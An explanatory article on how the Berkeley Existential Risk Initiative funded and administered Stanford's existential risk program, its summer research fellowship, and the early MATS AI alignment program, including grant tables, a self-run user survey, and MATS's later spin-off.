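# The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative's support for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and student programs

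## How an outside charity helps a university program

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is an independent US charity that gives free practical help to university groups working on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction, permanent collapse, or lasting loss of humanity's potential. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) is a program of Stanford faculty and students concerned with the same problem. From SERI's early years, BERI gave it money and services for a summer research fellowship, its general work, and the first rounds of MATS, a mentored research program in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend).

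SERI is part of Stanford. Despite its name, BERI has never been part of the University of California, Berkeley, or any other university, though its first client was a research group at Berkeley. BERI's staff now work remotely.

### The two organisations

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, founded BERI in early 2017 and asked the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaking fund supported by individual donors, for $50,000. According to the fund's *March 2017* payout report, it gave $14,838, all the money it had at the time, and other donors made up the rest. The fund's manager thought a charity outside any university could serve several institutions and move faster than a university could. The manager also knew Critch personally, counted that in the project's favour, and planned to review after a year or two how helpful BERI had been.

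At first BERI gave grants as well as services. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists two grants from September 2017, each worth $100,000. One went to the Future of Life Institute and the other to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both nonprofits in the same field. BERI later handed off the grantmaking it did for its largest donor, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. By January 2024 BERI described collaboration with university research groups as its main focus.

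Sources disagree slightly about when Sawyer Bernath began running BERI. The *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, dates his leadership from 2020. The profile *Sawyer Bernath*, on the website of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives his term as executive director as 2019 to 2024. He probably joined in 2019 and took over from Critch in early 2020. Bernath has since left, and BERI's spring 2026 advertisement for a deputy director names Elizabeth Cooper, the former deputy, as executive director.

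SERI began with an email that Stephen Luby, an epidemiologist and professor of medicine at Stanford, sent in the summer of 2017 to Paul Edwards, a scholar of climate change and nuclear war whom Stanford had just hired. Luby had never met Edwards, but asked whether he would like to teach a course on preventing human extinction. Edwards told The Stanford Daily that he agreed within half an hour (*THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction*, 2020). The two first taught "Preventing Human Extinction" in spring 2019. The course covers climate change, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and misaligned artificial intelligence, and about 100 students were taking it by its second year.

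The interest surprised Luby. He heard from members of the campus effective altruism group, who try to direct their careers and money where evidence suggests they do the most good, and from Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. Those conversations led to SERI, which Stanford launched on 15 May 2020 with Luby and Edwards as co-leaders. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020) described an alliance of four parties: Edwards's program in Science, Technology and Society, the Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), Stanford Global Health, and the local effective altruists. Around 20 undergraduates took part at the start. Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, a charity evaluator's recommendation to donors, places the program within CISAC. SERI's stated subject is global catastrophic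 risk, which covers worldwide disasters whether or not they threaten extinction, so its remit is somewhat wider than its name suggests. SERI is still active, and its website lists a 2026 symposium on emerging technologies.

*BERI seeking new collaborators*, which Bernath posted as sawyer (2020) nine days before the Stanford launch, invited applications from any university-affiliated group or individual researcher whose projects concerned humanity's long-term future. Until then, BERI had worked with groups at Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge. Nothing in the post suggests that Bernath had Stanford in mind, but a new student program with ambitious plans and no administrative support of its own was the sort of applicant that could benefit.

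### From a request to a paid bill

BERI calls its standing arrangement with a group a "collaboration". It has invited applications every year or so, and the applicants it selects become eligible for its services rather than receiving money directly. According to its July 2023 call, common uses include equipment, software, food, an Uber account for travel, and hiring experts to support research.

After that, BERI mostly waits for the group to need something. *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty*, a forum post from BERI, gives examples: a research assistant for one month at two days' notice, a monthly software subscription, a contractor in another country, and a purchase from a supplier that the university does not support. A private company would arrange most of these in an afternoon. A university has to put them through payroll, approved suppliers and expense rules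 designed for an institution much larger than a research group, and it has no way to handle some requests at all.

BERI then decides whether to take the job on. In its 2017 funding proposal, BERI promised that its executive director would vet every task for impact and for "replaceability", roughly whether somebody else would do it anyway. BERI had a core staff of one until 2023, so it is very unlikely to have kept vetting each software subscription this closely. Since 2017, it has probably screened requests mostly by choosing which groups to accept.

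BERI helps the university groups with ordinary office work. When Cooper was deputy director, she logged her hours and found that she spent 35% of them directly supporting the groups, through check-in calls, hiring rounds, payments, reimbursements and purchasing. In October 2024, she estimated that about half of the work at BERI was unplanned, much of it answering new requests. The people BERI hires for a group work within that group and have no part in running BERI.

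In April 2026 BERI advertised for a part-time assistant on behalf of Jaime Fernández Fisac's Safe Robotics Laboratory at Princeton. The lab wanted someone with some background in robotics or AI to help with research operations, publications and outreach. The job was fully remote and paid $35 to $50 an hour for six months, starting at ten hours a week. At those hours, wages would total $9,100 to $13,000 over 26 weeks. BERI does the hiring, so the assistant will work for the lab without going through Princeton's own recruitment. BERI expected to extend the job if fundraising went well, which suggests that the position depends on money raised for it and that BERI's reserves could not fund it for years.

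BERI's services are free to the groups it helps, so donors have to pay for them. Some donations support the university collaboration program as a whole. In October 2023, for example, Open Philanthropy recommended $70,000 for the program so that BERI could take on a larger group of applicants for 2024. Other donations are for one named group, and BERI spends them only on that group. A grant of this kind funded SERI's summer stipends in 2021.

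BERI had only one or two staff, but it could act faster than a university with thousands. It explained in 2017 that it had few restrictions on what it could fund, could make spending decisions quickly, and could try several contractors on short jobs before committing to one. It gave two examples from its work with its first client, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. CHAI had arranged a workshop on short notice and outside working hours, when university staff were not available to set it up, so BERI hired an event coordinator. BERI also lent CHAI a web developer, who usually made changes the day they were requested. Smitha Milli, a student who had maintained the website until then, wrote that she could now spend more of her attention on AI safety.

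These are small favours, and the testimonials come from a fundraising document, but they show how BERI saves researchers hours of administration and sometimes gets things done that would otherwise have fallen through. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $403,890 in July 2017. Its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* grant page cites an "impression" that academic institutions often have difficulty spending flexibly on technical and administrative support, but gives no comparison of costs or delays. The difficulty does not seem limited to existential risk research. The BERI post on animal welfare and poverty says researchers in those fields are unlikely to escape such hurdles.

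### Collaboration, grant and fiscal sponsorship

Money meant for a program like SERI can travel by several routes, and the route determines whose rules govern the spending.

The most direct way for an outside charity to help a university program is to give it a grant. In January 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended $1.5 million over two years to SERI for student education about global catastrophic risks. The *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* page from Good Ventures, the foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, lists SERI as the recipient. SERI is part of Stanford, so the university presumably holds such money and pays it out under its own hiring and purchasing rules. Luby and Edwards could use the grant to plan fellowships, research and a speaker series, but not to bypass Stanford's procurement office.

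In a collaboration, BERI holds the money. The group asks for something and BERI pays the supplier or employee, so the university need not handle the funds. With the 2017 grant, for example, Open Philanthropy gave the money to BERI, which used it to pay its core staff and hire people to assist CHAI. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* page also lists BERI as the recipient of the 2021 stipend money, although the students belonged to SERI's program. Searching grant databases only under SERI's name will therefore miss some of its funding.

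Fiscal sponsorship is an arrangement in which a charity receives and manages money for a project that has no charitable status of its own. Donors give to the sponsor, which is legally responsible for how the project spends the money. According to its 2026 job advertisement, BERI offers "operational support and fiscal sponsorship" to research groups and other projects, and the new deputy will manage the sponsorship agreements and the budgets of individual projects.

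SERI already had a legal home at Stanford, but BERI could add a second pool of money with fewer restrictions. In practice this support can look like fiscal sponsorship, because a charity that holds $210,000 for another organisation's fellowship is doing much of what a fiscal sponsor does. If BERI closed, however, SERI would lose a convenience but continue to exist, whereas a sponsored project would need to find another charity before it could take in charitable money again.

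### What the groups themselves reported

The best evidence on whether any of this helps is a survey that BERI ran in January 2022. It sent questions to 58 people, with at least one from each of its 14 university collaborations at the time, and received 28 anonymous replies. On average, respondents reported that:

- 35% of the projects BERI helped would probably not have happened without it;
- 54% would still have happened, but more slowly or at a greater cost in the respondent's own time or effort;
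- 1% became slower or more difficult because of BERI's involvement.

Going by the first two figures, BERI's help apparently made little difference to about a tenth of projects. The third figure, just under 1%, is an average from a smaller group of 23 people. Of these, 22 put the share at zero and one put it at 20%.

Even a figure near 35% would be striking for a service that consists largely of paying invoices, but the estimate may be too high. BERI conducted the survey itself, and the respondents were receiving a free service that they presumably wanted to keep. BERI also favoured recent recipients, having helped 47 of the 58 during 2021. Recent users remember the details better, but dissatisfied groups that had stopped using BERI were less likely to be surveyed. On the harsh assumption that all 30 people who did not reply would have answered "none" to the first question, the 35% falls to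 about 17%.

BERI also notes in a footnote that its averages weight every respondent equally, even though it worked on more projects with some collaborators than with others. This could distort the averages substantially. For example, if one respondent had a single project and credited BERI with its existence, while another had nine and credited BERI with the existence of one tenth of them, the average of their answers would be 55%, but only 19% of the projects would owe their existence to BERI. Weighting by project could raise or lower BERI's actual figure, and BERI did not publish the numbers needed to tell which.

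The written comments are more positive than the statistics and perhaps more informative. BERI printed ten lightly edited answers about what people liked, and left out one survey comment that it could not make anonymous. Respondents repeatedly praised BERI's speed and how little administrative time it asks of the people it helps. One doubted whether they could have set up their organisation without BERI. Another described processes that were "otherwise incredibly painful or impossible". A few months later, BERI (2022) linked to the results in its next call for applicants.

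Only four people's answers appear under the question about dislikes. One person wished there were more of BERI, and another could think of nothing. A third found BERI's advice good about 90% of the time but regretted following it at least once. The fourth became ineligible for BERI's support after leaving the organisation it was helping, and had to move their operations elsewhere.

BERI published no breakdown of the survey by university, so there is no figure for SERI. The replies were anonymous, so it is impossible to tell whether anyone at Stanford answered. The fourth complaint may still apply more to a program like SERI than to a permanent laboratory, because BERI's help is tied to the group and students lose it when they leave.

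## BERI's money for the Stanford program and its summer fellowship

BERI was working with SERI by early April 2021, less than a year after SERI's launch. The best clue to when this work began is a change in where two donors sent their money. In the second half of 2020, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) recommended that Jaan Tallinn give SERI $69,000 and that Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, give it $56,000, with both sums going to Stanford University. Six months later, its *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) listed the same donors' money under "BERI-SERI Collaboration", with BERI as the receiving charity. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), a payout report from the Long-Term Future Fund, describes a grant to SERI "via" BERI with a payout date of 2 April.

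BERI and SERI therefore probably agreed on their arrangement around the turn of the year, though BERI could have paid for a few small things earlier out of its general funds. BERI's *Transparency* page lists annual reports for 2020 and 2021, which may give an exact date.

SERI's founding date is slightly unclear. CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Conference* page gives 2019, but the public launch was in May 2020. Open Philanthropy mentions an earlier grant from December 2019, so CISAC may be dating SERI from its first funding.

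### The grants

The table covers SERI's fellowship and general work, and leaves out grants for MATS.

| Route | Donor | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through BERI | Open Philanthropy | $210,000 | March or May 2021 | Fellowship stipends |
| Through BERI | Long-Term Future Fund, according to EA Funds | $60,000 | April 2021 | General support |
| Through BERI | Jaan Tallinn, recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $333,000 | First half of 2021 | General support |
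| Through BERI | Jed McCaleb, recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $14,000 | First half of 2021 | General support |
| Through BERI | Open Philanthropy | $400,000 | June 2022 | Fellowship |
| Direct to Stanford | Jaan Tallinn, recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $69,000 | Second half of 2020 | General support |
| Direct to Stanford | Jed McCaleb, recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $56,000 | Second half of 2020 | General support |
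| Direct to Stanford | Open Philanthropy | $1,500,000 over two years | January 2021 | Student education |
| Direct to Stanford | Open Philanthropy | $630,000 | After January 2021 | General support |

If the donors paid every sum in full, about $1.02 million (31% of the total) went through BERI and $2.26 million went directly to Stanford. The Tallinn and McCaleb figures are the least certain, because in both rounds the Survival and Flourishing Fund warned that some grants might not happen if the donors found them too difficult or slow to finalise. If none of the four Tallinn and McCaleb sums were paid, BERI's share would fall to 24%.

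The real total is probably higher. The table has no figure for Open Philanthropy's December 2019 support, and Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* lists SERI without an amount. BERI publishes donors' names only with their permission, so a private gift for the Stanford work could easily be missing too.

Good Ventures dates the $210,000 grant to May 2021 on its page for the grant, but in its notice of the 2022 grant it refers to "March 2021 support", as does Open Philanthropy. Perhaps Open Philanthropy made its decision in March and the money was transferred in May. In that case SERI would have known before applications closed on 21 April that it could pay its fellows.

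In July 2022 the EA Forum's entry on SERI listed $125,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the sum of the two 2020 grants to Stanford. The entry omitted the $347,000 recommended through BERI in the following round but included $60,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which had listed that amount under SERI's name.

### How the donors decided

The Survival and Flourishing Fund reaches its figures through the "S-process", short for simulation process. In each of these rounds, six advisers estimated how much good an extra dollar to each applicant would do, given how much the applicant had already received. An adviser might think that SERI's first $100,000 would do a great deal of good and its fourth very little. The donors separately rated how much they valued deferring to each adviser. Software then combined the two sets of numbers, and the donors could adjust the result.

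The fund designed this process to favour applicants that at least one adviser is excited about, and any adviser can veto a public endorsement. Tallinn's $333,000 therefore suggests that at least one of the six advisers rated the Stanford collaboration highly and none objected strongly enough to block it, but it is poor evidence of their average opinion. Among the BERI collaborations Tallinn was advised to support in that round, Stanford's amount was second to the $478,000 for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and well above the $37,000 for Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

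Ozzie Gooen, a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, explained much more fully why a donor would send SERI's money through BERI. Gooen had used BERI to pay contractors on an earlier project and was confident that the project could not have hired them otherwise. In the EA Funds report, Gooen argued that BERI's ability to pay for things universities tend not to fund mattered more than its practical help, and suspected that the most prestigious universities sometimes have the most restrictive rules.

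Gooen also considered it rather safe to spend money on making existing projects run more smoothly. Gooen guessed that a dollar given to BERI for a group's requests would do somewhat more good than an extra dollar given to the group itself. Otherwise, the fund would have paid the group. The guess seems right for a contractor whom Stanford would take months to hire. It is less obviously right for stipends, because $7,500 is worth the same to a student whoever sends it. BERI's advantage there depends on whether Stanford could have paid the student at all.

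SERI planned to spend the $60,000 on about a year of stipends and research support, seed grants for graduate students, a spring conference and future courses. Some of the money would also cover BERI's running costs. Gooen called the grant "a fairly easy bet" after hearing glowing reviews from a few people close to the Stanford effective altruism community, who were well placed to know the program but also likely to be sympathetic to it.

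Gooen's main hesitation was whether the Long-Term Future Fund would add independent judgement, since it could easily defer to Open Philanthropy about which groups deserved money. Open Philanthropy already supported SERI, and both Open Philanthropy and BERI wanted SERI to have a wider range of donors. The smaller funders also overlapped somewhat, as Oliver Habryka, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's three regular managers, was an adviser in both Survival and Flourishing Fund rounds.

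### What the fellowship asks of students

Most of the money that SERI's donors earmarked at BERI was for the summer research fellowship, in which students spend ten weeks on a research project with a mentor. According to SERI's application guide, written after the first round, applicants submit a proposal of under 500 words. It must contain a research question, a method for answering it, an argument that the work would reduce the risk of a global or existential catastrophe, and their main doubts about the idea.

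Under the guide, a project must make an existential catastrophe less likely, even if only very slightly. Being about a serious subject such as climate change or pandemics is not enough. The guide's good example is a question about what climate models imply for the worst outcomes of solar geoengineering, meaning deliberate attempts to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Its counterexample is a question about how climate change is affecting health in California, which matters to many people but whose answer is unlikely to help prevent the end of civilisation. Both are teaching examples, and SERI does not say whether it accepted the proposals they came from.

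The guide's other weak examples have more ordinary problems. Finding the best government policies against pandemics is too large a project for ten weeks. Asking which institutions would better represent future generations repeats work that several papers have already done. One applicant described their entire method as "I will use my studies of economics to answer my research question." The guide contrasts this with a plan to go through a database of climate laws, record which ones refer to a target, and write a program to extract the useful information.

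Finally, applicants have to explain who might use their findings and how the research would reach those people. This is a lot to ask of an undergraduate, and at least one of SERI's funders did not expect much direct benefit. Gooen wrote about a similar Swiss program in the same EA Funds report, and said that summer projects often do not seem directly useful but hint at more useful work later. Gooen cared more about what students might do afterwards than about what their projects might achieve, which was one of SERI's criteria for choosing them.

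### From Stanford to the world and back

The first fellowship, in 2020, was for Stanford undergraduates. The Stanford Daily reported stipends of $7,500 and plans for 10 to 20 projects, all funded by Open Philanthropy, so the stipends would have cost between $75,000 and $150,000. The program ran remotely from 22 June to 28 August. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, the president of the campus effective altruism group, helped design it. He said it received scores of detailed applications and that climate change was the most popular subject.

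The newspaper added that accepting every proposal would have cost millions of dollars. That is hard to reconcile with the stipend, since 100 students at $7,500 each would cost only $750,000. Either SERI received several hundred proposals, or it expected large costs beyond the stipends, or the newspaper exaggerated.

In 2021 the program stayed online but opened to applicants anywhere in the world. SERI (2021) explained that FHI was not running its own summer fellowship that year and that FHI's staff had offered to help with SERI's. This was the first summer for which Open Philanthropy sent stipend money through BERI. At the 2020 rate, $210,000 would pay for 28 stipends, which would fit a program somewhat larger than the one planned for 2020, but SERI may have paid a different amount in 2021.

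SERI's *Summer 2021 Undergraduate Research Fellowship* page features nine projects, though there may have been more. One fellow modelled a global outbreak of a hypothetical form of H5N1 bird flu that spreads between people. Another worked out balanced diets for a world that has suddenly lost much of its sunlight. Others studied nationalism and nuclear risk in India, China's AI policy, the safety of engineered communities of microbes, and whether self-enforcing treaties could make technology races less dangerous. Most of the titles fit the guide's criteria well. The title "Novel Ecosystems: The New Normal and Management Approaches" has a less obvious link to human extinction.

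For 2022, SERI moved the fellowship to Berkeley and ran it in person. SERI aimed it mainly at undergraduates and graduate students but let anyone apply, and added projects on "field building", which means bringing more people into this kind of work (SERI, 2022). Applicants had just over two weeks to apply. SERI could not help with visas, so international applicants could only join remotely.

Open Philanthropy's $400,000 came in June, around the time the program began. The grant supported BERI's collaboration with SERI on the whole program, and an in-person summer in Berkeley could involve rent, food and travel as well as stipends. Also dividing this grant by $7,500, which gives 53 stipends, would therefore probably be misleading.

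By 2025 the fellowship was again open only to Stanford students. SERI (2025) promised weekly advice from a mentor, who could be a professor, a postdoctoral researcher or someone from industry. CISAC (2026) offered $8,000 for the following summer, up 7% from 2020, an increase well below inflation over the same period. Fellows had to work full time on campus, where CISAC gave them desks, and finish with a poster and a presentation. The listing showed 164 active applications. If SERI had as many places as it planned in 2020, there would be 8 to 16 applications per place.

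Open Philanthropy paid BERI to support the fellowship for the two summers when it was open to people outside Stanford. That may well be the main reason for using BERI. A university can easily pay its own students a summer stipend, but paying a student at another university, perhaps in another country, is the kind of job BERI exists to do. None of the grant pages gives this as the reason. BERI may instead have been faster, or Open Philanthropy may have preferred to keep the stipends separate from its large grant to Stanford.

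BERI is probably no longer involved in the fellowship. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 announcement mentions BERI, but this is weak evidence because SERI's 2021 and 2022 announcements didn't either. Stronger evidence is that CISAC now takes applications through a Stanford website, and the fellows are Stanford students who work in a Stanford building, which leaves little for an outside charity to do.

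### Conferences and reading groups

The Long-Term Future Fund's grant is also the clearest link between BERI and SERI's public events. The planned uses of the $60,000 included a spring conference, and the fund's payout date was about two weeks before SERI's conference on 17 and 18 April 2021. BERI may have paid some of that conference's costs, but the money could equally have been for a conference the next spring, and the plan doesn't prove that BERI paid for either.

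The 2021 conference took place online. In *What Questions Should We Ask Speakers at the Stanford Existential Risks Conference?*, kuhanj (2021) invited EA Forum readers to suggest questions beforehand. The speakers included the AI researcher Stuart Russell and Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia.

In April 2023 SERI held a larger conference at Stanford, with remote sessions. SERI (2023) advertised more than 40 speakers and panelists besides the main ones, but could not cover attendees' travel. BERI often pays for travel on behalf of its university groups, so either SERI did not ask or nobody had given BERI the money. In 2026 SERI held sessions on biodefense, the effects of AI on society and public attitudes to strategic risks, according to CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026* (2026).

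SERI also ran at least four reading groups in its early years. One covered existential risk and the social sciences, and another introduced students to AI safety. A biosecurity group met jointly with Cambridge University, and a fourth read *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk. The groups cost very little, and there is no sign that BERI was involved.

### Founders Pledge's assessment

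Founders Pledge made the most detailed public case for giving money to SERI. It liked that SERI was young and small enough for one donor to make a large difference, while Stanford and CISAC gave it credibility and access to policymakers. Founders Pledge cited the speakers at the 2021 conference as evidence that SERI could already bring important people together. It also hoped that other leading universities would copy Stanford, and that a prestigious postdoctoral position would make applied work on these risks more respectable among academics.

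Founders Pledge's suggestions for new funding had little to do with BERI. It proposed about $100,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher who would also teach, and another $100,000 a year towards the salary of Edwards, who did not have a tenured position and relied on grants and gifts. BERI can hire a contractor or pay a stipend but cannot appoint someone to teach at Stanford, so giving directly to the university makes more sense for these purposes, even if it is slower.

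Founders Pledge's recommendation of SERI is not fully independent of Open Philanthropy, SERI's main funder. Founders Pledge relied on Open Philanthropy's research and judgement, and disclosed that Open Philanthropy had made unrelated grants to Founders Pledge itself. The two organisations' endorsements therefore gave donors less evidence than two independent ones would have.

Founders Pledge thought SERI could plausibly persuade students to spend all or part of their careers on these risks, and that some might become leading scholars or policymakers. But it expected the effects to be slow and hard to measure. An undergraduate may not be in a position to do much good for many years, and SERI will be only one of several influences on what they choose to do.

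That doubt still applies, because a first-year student who joined the fellowship in 2020 would typically have graduated in 2023 and would now be only about three years into a career or partway through a PhD. SERI could learn more by tracking both the fellows and the applicants who narrowly missed a place, since both groups were interested enough to write a proposal. It received 164 applications for a single summer, so it should have plenty of people to compare.

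## MATS and other student and early-career programs

Most of the money that BERI handled for SERI went to MATS, which SERI started as a trial in autumn 2021. On 5 December, ozhang, evhub and Victor W (2021) wrote in *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* that the trial had been running for six weeks, so it must have begun in late October. Hubinger, an alignment researcher, was the program's first mentor.

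Open Philanthropy recommended three grants totalling $195,000 to BERI for a two-month program in which students would research alignment problems under supervision. It dates this support to November 2021, so SERI had probably started the trial before the money was certain.

### From a trial to a separate charity

The second cohort was a much larger undertaking. In April 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended three more grants to BERI, totalling $1,008,127. Participants, whom MATS called scholars, attended talks and workshops, carried out their own research under a mentor, and got to know alignment researchers in Berkeley. By 2023 the program lasted ten weeks.

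The table shows Open Philanthropy's grants for MATS. AI Safety Support is a separate nonprofit that helps people enter the field.

| Date | Purpose | To BERI | To AI Safety Support | To MATS itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | First program | $195,000 | – | – |
| April 2022 | Second cohort | $1,008,127 | – | – |
| November 2022 | Third cohort | $2,047,268 | $1,538,000 | – |
| June 2023 | Fourth cohort | $428,942 | $1,240,840 | – |
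| November 2023 | Program support | $2,641,368 | $732,631 | – |
| May and June 2024 | Program support | – | $2,381,609 | $3,382,029 |

BERI's column totals $6.32 million, about six times what donors sent or planned to send through BERI for SERI's fellowship and general work. In addition to Open Philanthropy's funding, Cause IQ, a database of US charities, lists $881,000 from Founders Pledge to BERI for two Berkeley research centres and a London branch of MATS, without a breakdown.

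It is unclear why Open Philanthropy used two charities. For the third cohort, it gave BERI 57% of the money and AI Safety Support the rest. BERI's share then fell to 26% and rose to 78%, so Open Philanthropy wasn't gradually phasing BERI out. Separate internal budgets may be part of the reason, but they can't fully explain it. For the fourth cohort, Open Philanthropy filed BERI's grant under risks from advanced AI and its grants to AI Safety Support under building the community of people who work on catastrophic risks. For the third cohort, it filed both charities' grants under AI.

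BERI spent $3,722,621 on MATS in 2023, including $541,552 in grants, according to its tax return for that year. This was 54% of BERI's total spending and more than it had spent on everything in 2022. BERI also employed the program's two co-directors, Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith. Kidd received $155,465 in pay and benefits and Smith received $143,237, both slightly more than Bernath, who was running BERI.

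BERI spent $1.57 million on travel and $434,406 on premises across all its programs in 2023. The return does not break these costs down by program, but bringing dozens of people together for ten weeks probably accounted for much of both. BERI therefore provided the legal and financial structure for a program with a bigger budget than all its other work combined.

MATS left SERI before it left BERI. Open Philanthropy's notices for the fourth cohort, which Longterm Wiki's *Grant* entry dates to June 2023, still describe MATS as SERI's program. By November, Open Philanthropy described it as a collaboration between BERI and AI Safety Support and did not mention SERI. The name had changed from "ML Alignment Theory Scholars" to "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars", and the subjects now included AI governance and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models).

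The notices give no reason for the separation, but by then little about MATS still depended on Stanford. Its scholars gathered in Berkeley, its directors were BERI employees, and two outside charities held its money. SERI's name may have helped MATS attract its first applicants and mentors when it was unknown, and would have mattered less once MATS had a reputation.

The change also altered BERI's role. While MATS belonged to SERI, BERI was helping a university group, which is a collaboration in the usual sense. Without SERI, MATS had no university backing and depended on its sponsors for charitable status. MATS's *Financial Transparency* page applies the term "fiscally sponsored" to the whole period before 2024.

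MATS Research, the program's own charity, already existed in 2023. It lists a Form 990-N for that year, the short return that US charities file when they have very little income. BERI sent it $1,000 on 29 January 2024 and $499,000 four days later. These add up to $500,000, so the first payment was probably a test. Two more payments of $500,000 followed in May and June, and a last one of $450,000 in March 2025. MATS lists all of these as donations, but BERI was probably passing on money that donors had given it for MATS.

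BERI's role as sponsor therefore ended around the start of 2024, though BERI took more than a year to finish transferring the money. AI Safety Support stayed involved a little longer, as Open Philanthropy recommended $2,381,609 to it for MATS in May 2024. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research* grant in June went directly to the new charity.

### MATS's growth and its alumni

In a 2024 appeal on Manifund, a website where projects raise money, MATS said it had grown from 30 scholars and 5 mentors to 60 scholars and 15 mentors. By early 2026, it reported 90 scholars and over 40 mentors in its most recent cohort. The number of scholars per mentor has therefore fallen from six to about two, so each scholar should get more attention unless the newer mentors have less time for them. MATS estimates that adding a scholar costs about $25,000, not counting staff.

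Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research* entry lists a two-year grant of $23,648,000 from Open Philanthropy, dated May 2025. The database marks this record as failing a source check, but the amount is probably right. MATS reports receiving $11,823,980 from the same funder in July 2025, which is $20 less than half the grant and would fit a first annual instalment.

According to MATS's appeal on Manifund, some alumni went on to work at the AI companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the UK government's AI security institute, and CHAI at Berkeley. Alumni have also founded at least nine organisations, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Timaeus, which does alignment research.

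These results are impressive for a program about two years old, but a list of successes does not show how typical they are. Five cohorts of 30 to 60 people would make 150 to 300 scholars. Nine organisations is a lot for a group that size, though some founders were presumably talented and determined enough to have started something anyway. People also disagree about which outcomes are good. Someone who thinks the leading AI companies are making the world more dangerous might count a job at one of them as a failure.

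It is even harder to say how much of this is due to BERI. The mentors taught the scholars, MATS's staff ran the program, and Open Philanthropy paid for most of it. BERI handled the money, so its contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if somebody else had done that. From the third cohort onwards, that difference may have been small, because AI Safety Support was already doing a similar job and could perhaps have taken on the rest.

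BERI probably mattered most at the beginning, when SERI had an idea, a mentor and very little time. If SERI would have needed three months to find another way to pay people, BERI deserves credit for MATS starting three months sooner, which is valuable but much less so than everything the alumni have done since. If the delay would have caused SERI to give up on the program, BERI's share of the credit is far larger. There is no good way to tell which is closer to the truth.

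### BERI's calls for applicants

Most groups came to BERI through its open calls. In January 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended $150,000 to BERI to help it establish new collaborations, and BERI published its first call that May. sawyer put the value of BERI's support for university groups at over $1 million since 2017. The figure was over $2 million in the next call, over $4 million in May 2022 and over $6 million in July 2023. Stanford first appears among the named universities in BERI's 2022 call.

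The first three calls were open to any university-affiliated group or individual with a suitable project. They were aimed mainly at researchers but did not rule out students. The 2023 call was narrower, and a student society that runs reading groups would have had trouble fitting its description of applicants. *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators* (elizabethcooper and sawyer, 2023) invited "research groups and individual academics" and encouraged academics to apply if their research fitted BERI's mission.

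The 2023 call was also for "trial" collaborators, who could get the same kinds of help as BERI's established groups. BERI describes the trial program, in text reproduced by Cause IQ, as similar to the main one but smaller and more exploratory, with a wider variety of academic groups. This seems a sensible way to choose whom to support, because an application can show that a group does relevant research, but BERI can only find out how often the group needs help by working with it for a while.

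The program grew quickly. BERI had 14 university collaborations in January 2022, and that July *BERI is hiring a Deputy Director* (sawyer, 2022) gave the number of research groups as 22. By early 2024 BERI was working with 37 university groups. It had taken on twice as many new collaborators in 2023 as in any earlier year. In April 2026 BERI reported more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries.

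The last figure may not be comparable with the others. On its 2026 home page, BERI reports having supported over 115 groups and projects to date, and elsewhere it reports more than 150 "collabs" in total. BERI also now sponsors projects outside universities, which the earlier counts of university groups would have excluded. It has clearly grown a great deal since early 2024, though perhaps less than threefold.

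Losing MATS does not seem to have made BERI smaller. In 2023 it spent $3.23 million on work other than MATS. In 2024 it spent $7.57 million in total, or about $6.07 million after subtracting that year's transfers to MATS Research. Some of that $6.07 million may have covered MATS's costs early in the year, so the comparison may overstate the growth of BERI's other work.

BERI shows some signs of strain. Its April 2026 advertisement for a deputy director describes a job that would be five or six roles at a larger organisation, and mentions that BERI had just published its first blog post in nearly two years. In March 2025, Cause IQ listed BERI's California charity registration as delinquent, a status that usually results from late or incomplete paperwork. Charities often fix such lapses quickly, and BERI may well have done so, but the lapse matters because groups rely on BERI to be good at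 administration.

### Few student groups among the collaborators

Very few of BERI's known collaborators are student programs. Its 2023 tax return lists its main collaborations as those with research groups at Berkeley, MIT, Oxford, Cambridge, UMass Amherst, Stanford and Princeton. Its 2026 home page mentions "fellowship programs" in general terms. Apart from SERI and MATS, grant records confirm only two programs for students or early-career people, each run by a university group.

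The first is at CHAI. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,050,000 over two years for BERI's collaboration with CHAI, to provide interns with stipends, software and computing power. This grant is slightly larger than the total that donors sent or planned to send through BERI for SERI's fellowship and general work. CHAI probably wants BERI to handle this because interns come and go, and some will need expensive computing at short notice.

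The second is the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, whose summer fellowship closely resembles SERI's. According to the University of Chicago, undergraduates and graduate students spend ten weeks on campus researching threats from AI, pathogens, nuclear weapons and pressures such as climate-induced migration. For 2025, they could take $7,500 with free housing and meals, or $9,500 if they lived off campus.

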